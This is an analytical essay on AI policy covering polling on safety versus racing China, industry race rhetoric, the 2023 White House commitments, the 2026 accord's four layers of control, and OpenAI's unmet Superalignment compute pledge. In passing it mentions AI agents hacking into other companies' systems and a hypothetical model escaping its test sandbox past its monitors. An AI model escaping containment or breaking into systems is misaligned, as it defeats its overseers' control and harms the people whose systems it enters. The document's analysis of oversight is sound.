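Most people want both safe AI and new AI, so a more informative survey makes them choose. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The researchers randomly varied three features of each proposal:

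- whether it aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
- whether governments or technology firms would write the rules
- whether the rules would be national or international

People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a 12-point lead for safety. That lead was roughly four times as large as the preference for governments over firms or for international over national rules. It would have been larger if about 43% of pairs hadn't contained two proposals with the same aim. When the aims differed, the split works out to roughly 60 to 40.

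The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and more modest in India. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.072). It became significant when Lundgren and Tallberg dropped the weights that adjust the sample to match the population. Chinese respondents therefore seem to have a weaker preference for safety, but there is no sign that they prefer innovation. They also agreed more strongly than any other group that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.4 in the United States.

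People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly. This would be expected if safety framing works by making risks more vivid, but people who fear AI may differ from others in many ways. The proposals also didn't mention losing to a rival country, which opponents of regulation usually warn about.

### How the question changes the answer

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) seems to support those opponents. In a survey of 2,000 Americans, 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. RAND, a policy research institute, concluded that the public agrees with the White House that AI is a contest the country must win. But respondents did not have to give anything up for the lead. The 72% also includes people who answered 6, just above the middle of the scale, and about 56% gave a score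 of 8 or more. When Pew Research Center (2026) offered verbal answers instead of numbers, around four in ten Americans called US leadership extremely or very important, and 22% called it not too important or not at all important.

When pollsters ask about regulation alone, respondents favour more of it. In a poll from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much.

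Several pollsters have asked people to choose between AI safety and speed. Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reported that 80% chose the rules. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which is chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and has warned that America could lose its technological lead. The result is more believable because a sponsor with that outlook had little reason to seek it. But "maintain" suggests that the rules already exist, and people may be reluctant to remove a protection they think they have.

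The polling firm Change Research explicitly mentioned China when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and a majority wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A year earlier, a majority in another of the firm's surveys had wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. RAND's finding and the safety polls are therefore compatible, because many Americans want to be ahead but most would not give up safety rules for it.

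Poll results also depend on which alternatives respondents are offered. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters who saw the case against regulation still preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. That case includes the warning that premature rules would cede ground to China, according to the institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). However, hardly any members of Congress have to choose between mandatory standards and no regulation, so a poll comparing strict rules with light ones would be more informative.

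America's New Majority Project ran the poll closest to an experiment on race framing. It asked respondents the same question before and after they considered the threat of China leading the world in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits. The poll had no comparison group, and respondents who are asked a question again right after a warning may take it as a cue that the warning should affect their answer.

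| Poll | What people had to weigh | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Importance of US leadership, with no cost | 72% gave at least 6 out of 10 |
| Pew Research Center | The same, with verbal answers | About 40% extremely or very important |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Too little or too much regulation, with no cost | 65% too little, 8% too much |
| Vigers and Lall | Safety rules against speed | 80% rules, 9% speed |
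| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards against no regulation | 78% standards, 8% none |
| America's New Majority Project | Speed against limits, after a warning about China | 33% speed, 50% limits |

Sponsors also decide which questions to ask and which answers to publicise. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, musicians and writers whose jobs AI threatens, commissioned a poll in which AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than being ahead of China. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported that the group called the issue "vote-moving". The poll's result is consistent with the other polls, but the coalition would have had less reason to publicise the opposite result.

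### Whether opinion reaches lawmakers and developers

Public opinion could influence AI developers through new laws, customers or their own staff. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined the first step toward new laws by comparing 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. When the public tweeted more about AI in general or its economic side, members of Congress tended to do the same afterwards, but public discussion of ethics had no such influence.

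About 28% of Congress's AI tweets raised ethical or social issues, compared with 5% of the public's, so members seem to have picked up these concerns from someone other than the public. Schiff warns that a method based on timing can only suggest causes. The tweets also predate ChatGPT, and Congress may find it harder to ignore voters who now use AI every day.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety less strongly than others did. Most people who run AI companies fit that description, so safety framing may work less well on them than polls of the general public suggest.

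Customers don't always act on what they tell pollsters either. Someone who tells Gallup that AI should develop more slowly may still subscribe to the most capable model. RAND points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025. Yet most Americans in RAND's survey that spring said Chinese leadership in AI would concern them. The people who downloaded the app may not have been the ones who were concerned, but the episode fits the pattern in Amsalem and Zoizner's review, where framing affected attitudes much more than behaviour.

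### How companies and officials have used the race

Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used those fears. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told senators that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put the United States behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute quotes from his notes for a hearing, which a photographer captured. The notes included a reply to any proposal to split up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies."

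Lobbyists then applied the argument to one proposal after another:

- **Competition law.** In 2021 an industry group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that antitrust bills threatened national security. Former senior defence officials signed a similar letter, and Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to.
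- **Privacy.** In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that a federal privacy bill could hold American companies back in a "global race with China".
- **Safety testing.** In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test powerful models before release. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
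- **State laws.** In 2025 supporters of a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI ran advertisements about China getting the upper hand, according to Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*.

OpenAI's suggestions for the 2025 AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times. According to the outlet Transformer, OpenAI invoked China for every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data. Transformer has its own viewpoint, since its largest funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, but the statements it quotes are on the public record.

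The record proves that companies used the race argument, but not that it worked, since legislators also reject bills because they are expensive, badly drafted or unpopular with local employers. In some cases the argument plainly failed. In his 2021 order on competition, President Biden declared that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. In 2026, a year after the Action Plan put winning first, companies made safety promises at the White House.

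The clearest link between race messages and deployment is in the military. Arbel and Tokson quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the military to integrate AI into a variety of systems and said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth gave the race as the reason for using AI sooner and accepting less certainty about its behaviour. But officials who wanted the systems anyway would probably have given the same reason.

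### Whether the framing is accurate

A frame that suits lobbyists can still be true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing carefully before rejecting it. It rests on four assumptions:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate everyone else.
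3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. Somebody else is already racing or probably will.

Together these create a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two countries each get 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, because 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0, although both countries would do better if neither raced than if both did. Under these assumptions, a minister who describes AI as a race is only describing the situation. Supporters of racing add that researchers may need advanced models to learn how to align them, in which case slowing down would also delay safety.

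There is good evidence that the competition is real. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. The heads of several Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, and of training their own systems on the output.

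Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead in AI is worth having, but they dispute the idea that the race has a finish line. AI knowledge spreads through published papers, copied outputs, departing staff and espionage, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its rivals too. They acknowledge that some countries have kept a lead in stealth aircraft and chipmaking machinery for decades, but those technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas much of AI can be copied. An AI that rapidly improved itself might also create a lasting lead, though they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it down.

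American safety rules would shrink the US lead only slightly if Chinese developers advance mainly by copying, because the rules would slow both countries. The lead would shrink more if Chinese developers increasingly make their own discoveries, as Arbel and Tokson think has happened since o1. Their argument that the AI race has no finish line therefore doesn't settle how much regulation the United States can adopt without losing its lead.

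China's intentions are also disputed. Transformer reports that the country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. It also reports that the government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power, which a state project to build AGI would require. But a government could keep such a project secret, and private companies could build dangerous systems without one. The public evidence of intense commercial and military competition is stronger than the evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI.

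Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly dispute the payoffs of racing, arguing that it raises the risk of disasters that would also hit the winner, such as a preventive war or an AI that escapes human control. They concede that racing might be justified against an opponent who was certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible, partly because deterrence and offers of cooperation could change what the opponent does.

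### Whether race rhetoric is itself dangerous

In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of an AI race is risky even before anyone seriously races, because it can lead to neglect of safety and make conflict more likely. CSET also warned about neglect of safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Arbel and Tokson describe how that might happen. One country invests because it believes it is in a race, its rival sees the investment as a threat and responds, and each then treats the other's spending as proof that the race was real.

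Some evidence suggests that American rhetoric affects Chinese debate. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who thinks China's lenient rules may give its companies a short-term advantage over Western ones.

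This is weak evidence of causation. China has economic reasons to regulate its AI companies lightly regardless of what Americans say. It also doesn't always regulate them lightly. The AI Now Institute notes that Chinese regulators were getting tougher on Alibaba and Tencent while American lobbyists were citing China to resist antitrust laws in the US.

Defenders of race framing can also reply that avoiding the word "race" would not end the competition. In the prisoner's dilemma, the country that holds back alone gets the worst result, so a government that played down a real rival could put its citizens at risk. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning is most persuasive when the fourth assumption is uncertain, because a country that wrongly announces a race may provoke one. The 2019 experiment gives their warning little support, since the nationalist article did not noticeably increase Americans'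 support for military AI. But they were mainly concerned about governments and laboratories, and no experiment has yet tested race and safety messages on the people who decide when to release a model.

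## Safety promises made at the White House in 2023 and 2026

AI companies have twice made voluntary commitments to the White House to develop AI safely, under President Biden in 2023 and under President Trump in 2026. Researchers have had time to check whether companies kept the 2023 commitments, but the first deadlines under the 2026 commitments fall at the end of December 2026.

### The eight commitments of 2023

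Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House safety commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to honour them until regulations on the same issues took effect.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and answered them for all 16 companies.

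| Commitment | Questions | One of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the company's own models to find dangers ("red-teaming") | 3 | Two companies showed that they tested for every danger listed |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | All 16 belonged to a forum for sharing, but only two showed that they shared private information with the government |
| Protect the weights of unreleased models | 3 | Eleven companies scored zero |
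| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | Eight companies scored zero |
| Help people recognise AI-made audio and images | 4 | Fourteen companies got full marks |
| Publish reports on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | All 16 reported what their models could do |
| Give priority to research on risks to society | 4 | Two companies showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
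| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges and educate people about it | 3 | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |

A company earned a point if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence for a yes. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Many of the disagreements came from vague wording in the promises. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and the researchers had to decide what counted as empowering them.

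The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The study's text also lists Anthropic and Microsoft at 83%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, would then average 77%, but the study reports 74%, so at least one of the listed scores is probably too high. The ten companies outside the forum averaged 39%.

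Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and no company earned all three. Some signatories hardly develop models, so this commitment barely applied to them. Others may have kept quiet because describing their defences could help a thief. But for each point, at least one company disclosed enough to earn it, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more without much danger.

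### What a score based on disclosure can show

A point shows that a company published evidence of an action, but not that it did it well. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Google, Microsoft and Meta had programmes to reward people who found flaws. The programmes technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a good action even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

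Companies could also score well on promises that didn't apply to them. The average score for helping people recognise AI-made audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made neither received the points automatically. The seven companies that did make them averaged 84%.

The total score counts every question equally, so seven points depend on public reporting and only three on protecting model weights. A company could score 90% without publishing anything about how it protects its most dangerous model. A low score also does not necessarily mean a company broke its commitments, since most of them did not require companies to publish proof.

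None of this measures how much the promises changed what the companies did, because the researchers did not score the companies before they signed or compare them with similar companies that never signed. For instance, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would probably have published that anyway because customers want to know it before they buy.

The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 43% for the September group. This gap is weak evidence that the promises gradually made companies more careful, because the two groups signed only two months apart and both had at least 15 months to act before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments suited its businesses better. That group included most of the leading developers, several of which already had safety teams.

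A better study would calculate:

effect of signing = change in signatories' scores − change in similar non-signatories' scores

As an invented example, suppose signatories had improved from 40% to 60% while similar non-signatories had improved from 30% to 45%. Signing would account for 5 of the 20 points if the two groups would otherwise have improved by the same number of points. Real figures for this comparison would be hard to get because nearly every leading American developer signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on their actions six months after making a promise, partly to clarify whether the promise changed what they did.

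OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is one example of how a company behaved after it signed. According to Transformer, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing into a single week. A whistleblower told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI had promised to test its models but had not said how long it would spend on testing, so it could keep its promise without delaying the product. This is one person's account of one release, but unlike the scores, it concerns a decision about a product.

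### From safety to winning

Federal language about AI moved sharply away from safety in 2025. Biden's executive order of October 2023 was on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use" of AI. Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025, and three days later signed an order called *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The full title of the US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, begins with "Winning the Race".

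Government testing of AI models continued even as the word "safety" lost favour. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 that gave the Safety Institute access to their models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists developers' partnerships with the renamed Center and the White House voluntary commitments among the existing building blocks of a safety framework. The Action Plan also called for more testing of frontier models for national security risks and for research into making AI systems easier to control.

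If companies had been careful mainly because the government talked about safety, they should have become less careful when it stopped in 2025. Wang and colleagues' scores end three weeks before Trump took office, so scoring the same companies a year later would have allowed a before-and-after comparison. But it would not have isolated the effect of the language, because the rules changed too. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he also ended the duty of developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, while new rules in Europe and California required developers to disclose more.

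The 2023 commitments also outlasted Biden's order, because a president can revoke an order in a day but can't withdraw companies' promises. However, nobody in the new administration had much reason to check whether the companies were keeping them.

### The accord of September 2026

Trump hosted technology executives at the White House on 29 September 2026 and signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six of them. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* names the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. All the companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had been among the first to sign in 2023. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder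 attended the 2026 meeting, but neither company signed the accord.

The accord asks each company to set up four layers of control, which National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment. The accord specifically mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
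2. **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** This outsider independently assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive the reports from the internal team and the auditor and make sure that the company acts on them.

Suppose a model under test finds a way out of its sealed environment. The monitoring should raise an alarm. If it doesn't, the internal team should discover the fault. If the team misses the fault or managers overrule the team, the auditor should find it and tell the directors, who can then delay the release even if the chief executive objects. Banks use much the same arrangement so that managers aren't the only judges of their own controls.

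However, the accord imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, how auditors should test or what makes them independent of the company that pays them. Companies need not publish the audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method, although the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord also does not specify what directors must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, so a committee could read the report, ask for improvements and let the release go ahead.

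The accord is weaker on publication than the 2023 commitments, which at least asked companies to report publicly on their models' limits and risks. It could be stronger on access, since an auditor could, for example, inspect a company's defences against theft and confirm that they work without revealing them to thieves. That would solve the problem that made the scores for protecting model weights so hard to interpret, but only if the auditor's verdict became public.

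### Why the companies signed

The accord began with a company executive rather than a government campaign. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico that trace it to a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the White House meeting, Huang gathered support for it, and officials helped to shape the text. Companies that write their own promises can choose ones that require little change. AP notes that the signatories were already taking some of the steps in some form or had committed to them before. OpenAI, for instance, has had a safety committee on its board since 2024.

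Several pressures had built up by then. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, and the government had intervened in the release of some models. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI, and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

The accord's wording suggests that the break-ins influenced it. The 2023 commitments covered cyberattacks and the ability of AI to control systems, but the accord calls for companies to ensure that their own models do not hack into systems, as models had just done. This is moderate evidence, but not conclusive, because a cautious company might have wanted such a clause anyway.

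The government's safety framing is a less likely cause. Trump still supported rapid AI development and more data centres, and at the meeting he praised the executives for a technology that would bring "unbelievable growth". In this case, events and public pressure seem to have led to the safety promise, and the safety language came after them.

The government's intervention in model releases may also have made the accord less voluntary than it looks, because a company that ignored the accord would disappoint an administration that had recently shown it could delay products. If companies keep their word because of that threat, their compliance is due more to government power than to the promise.

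### Renaming artificial intelligence

On the same day, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The change applies to correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to laws, and agencies need not rewrite earlier regulations or contracts. According to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new name better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

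Trump's order that agencies replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" (SI) is almost purely a change in framing. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines SI as covering the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, so the systems and the rules that apply to them stayed the same. That could change, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition of SI for Congress to put into law.

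The new name stresses how powerful and promising the technology is, so it is neither race framing nor safety framing. Trump had complained to the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Hindustan Times reported that the change was meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

The new name may not have that effect. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, describing AI in human or mechanical terms made little or no difference to people's opinions. The name might even backfire, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people, which is what many of them fear most. If agencies follow the order literally, they will use the same word for a chatbot that answers questions about passports.

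### What the signatories had done by December

The administration's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that this started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

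The accord had no timetable until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed on.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
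| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

As of 6 December, no signatory appears to have named an auditor or formed a board committee under the accord. This does not break any promise, because none of the deadlines had passed. The commitments remain voluntary, and auditors have no set date to finish their work. The wording on boards is particularly loose, because the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) commits the companies only to "aim to" have the committee meet.

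Companies also have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards, so auditors hired in December may have to wait for a standard or help write one. The standards will be internal, so each company can set its own, and a company with low standards could pass its audit more easily than one with high standards. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, had warned in June that providers, not regulators, increasingly set the standards against which their own systems are measured.

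A company that fails to hire an auditor by 31 December is probably not taking the accord seriously. Hiring one is only weak evidence that the accord changed what the company does, since the company may have used outside evaluators already. Much better evidence would be a board committee postponing a release because of an auditor's finding, with records showing that managers had planned to go ahead. The companies don't have to publish audits, so outsiders might never learn of such a decision.

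### The Paris Call

Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed a similar promise, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". That wording gives companies more room to avoid outside testing than the White House accord does, but the accord does not ask companies to warn one another about incidents. The Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

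OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Google and Meta signed only the accord. The United States and China did not join the Paris Call, so it does little to reassure either country that the other's developers will be careful.

### For and against self-policing

Supporters of voluntary promises say companies can begin in weeks, while a law can take years and may be out of date when it arrives. They also argue that developers understand their systems better than officials do. National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed rules on how to build a model. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety.

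Promises can also serve as drafts of laws. Several people told Transformer in 2024 that the earlier commitments let policymakers see prototype policies in action. The 2026 accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into laws or regulations "over time". If a few companies show that outside audits are affordable and find real problems, legislators will have better evidence for requiring them of all companies.

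Critics object that companies can break voluntary promises without legal consequences, and are most tempted to when the promises matter most, such as when a test finds a flaw just before a profitable launch. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, warned against putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told AP that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

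Pascal's last point agrees with the models of competition between developers. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that commits to caution can slow its rivals, but only if they believe the commitment, and a private audit gives them little reason to. The accord also contains no promise to develop more slowly or spend more on safety, which are the choices that matter in the model.

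Another weakness is that the companies choose their own auditors. Listed companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law limits what else those auditors may sell them, and in the United States a regulator inspects the auditors' work. An AI company that dislikes a strict auditor can hire another. Common standards and published results would make this harder, and the signatories could adopt both without waiting for Congress.

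The two sides disagree most about whether voluntary promises lead to laws or take their place. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) argues that voluntary promises were never meant to be permanent and that treating them as a solution could produce a decade of promises with no enforceable accountability. The record since 2023 mostly supports this worry. The first signatories meant their commitments to last until regulation replaced them, yet three years later Congress had not made them binding and the White House was collecting new ones. But Biden issued a binding order within months of the 2023 commitments, and it ended because voters changed the government, not because companies had made promises. Congress might not have done more even if the companies had promised nothing.

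## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for safety research

Many of the White House commitments were too vague for outsiders to verify. In July 2023, the month it signed the first of those commitments, OpenAI also promised a fifth of its computing power for safety research. A promise of a stated share looks easier to check.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. They would test their methods by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the methods detected the misalignment.

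OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. The wording excludes compute secured after July 2023 and doesn't specify how much researchers would get each year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that even the team didn't know. One of his sources said it might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the compute in the fourth. Many people outside the company assumed it meant a fifth of everything OpenAI had.

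Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and the company's total compute then doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800 units. These invented figures show how far apart the interpretations of the promise are.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the July 2023 compute every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2.5% |
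| 5% of the July 2023 compute every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.6% |
| A little at first and most at the end | 1 | 2 | 2 | 15 | 20 | 1.9% |
| 20% of everything the company has | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

The most generous reading of the promise gives safety research 15 times as much compute as the least generous. If OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute at the end, it could provide a single unit of compute in the first year, and nobody could prove until July 2027 that it had broken the promise.

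The announcement was also unclear about who would get the compute. In the opening lines, OpenAI linked the 20% to the new team, but later it dedicated the compute to "superintelligence alignment" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI reassessed each team's share every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. The six said executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests.

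Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. The team had lost the one leader with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI didn't answer Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied to Leike in public. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. Managers may therefore have refused the requests partly because they had come to doubt this kind of research,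 not only because they wanted the chips for products.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarises it, and *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes its passage on the Superalignment team. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said that it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable work. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly replied that the commitment had never been realistic.

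Most of these witnesses are anonymous, the two articles may share sources, and people who lost a fight over resources may resent the winners. But their accounts agree, and Leike complained about compute under his own name. The team almost certainly received much less than OpenAI had led the public to expect.

It is harder to show that OpenAI broke the literal promise. Spreading the compute evenly over four years would have meant 5% a year, more than the reported 1% to 2%, but the lower figure fits a plan to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year. The New Yorker's percentage is also a share of the company's compute, which was probably growing. If the total had doubled since July 2023, 2% of it would equal 4% of the July 2023 amount. However, if Murati did call the commitment unrealistic, OpenAI probably wasn't saving most of the compute for later.

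### What the promise achieved

Leike told the New Yorker that the team was "a pretty effective retention tool". The promise may therefore have kept some safety researchers at OpenAI, although they might have found more compute elsewhere.

In December 2023 the team also published results from experiments in which a less powerful model successfully supervised a more powerful one. The weaker model stood in for people, who may have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute kept the team from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

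It is unclear how much of this research would have happened without Superalignment. The team absorbed OpenAI's previous alignment team, whose members would presumably have kept studying alignment anyway. Kahn doesn't mention any product that OpenAI changed or delayed because of the team's work. The promise seems to have failed mainly at the first step, since it did little to change OpenAI's budget.

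### How OpenAI reinterpreted the promise

Five senators wrote to Altman in July 2024 to ask whether OpenAI still planned to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating (US Senate, 2024). OpenAI had promised only 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. The senators left out that limit, so they asked about a larger promise than the one OpenAI had made.

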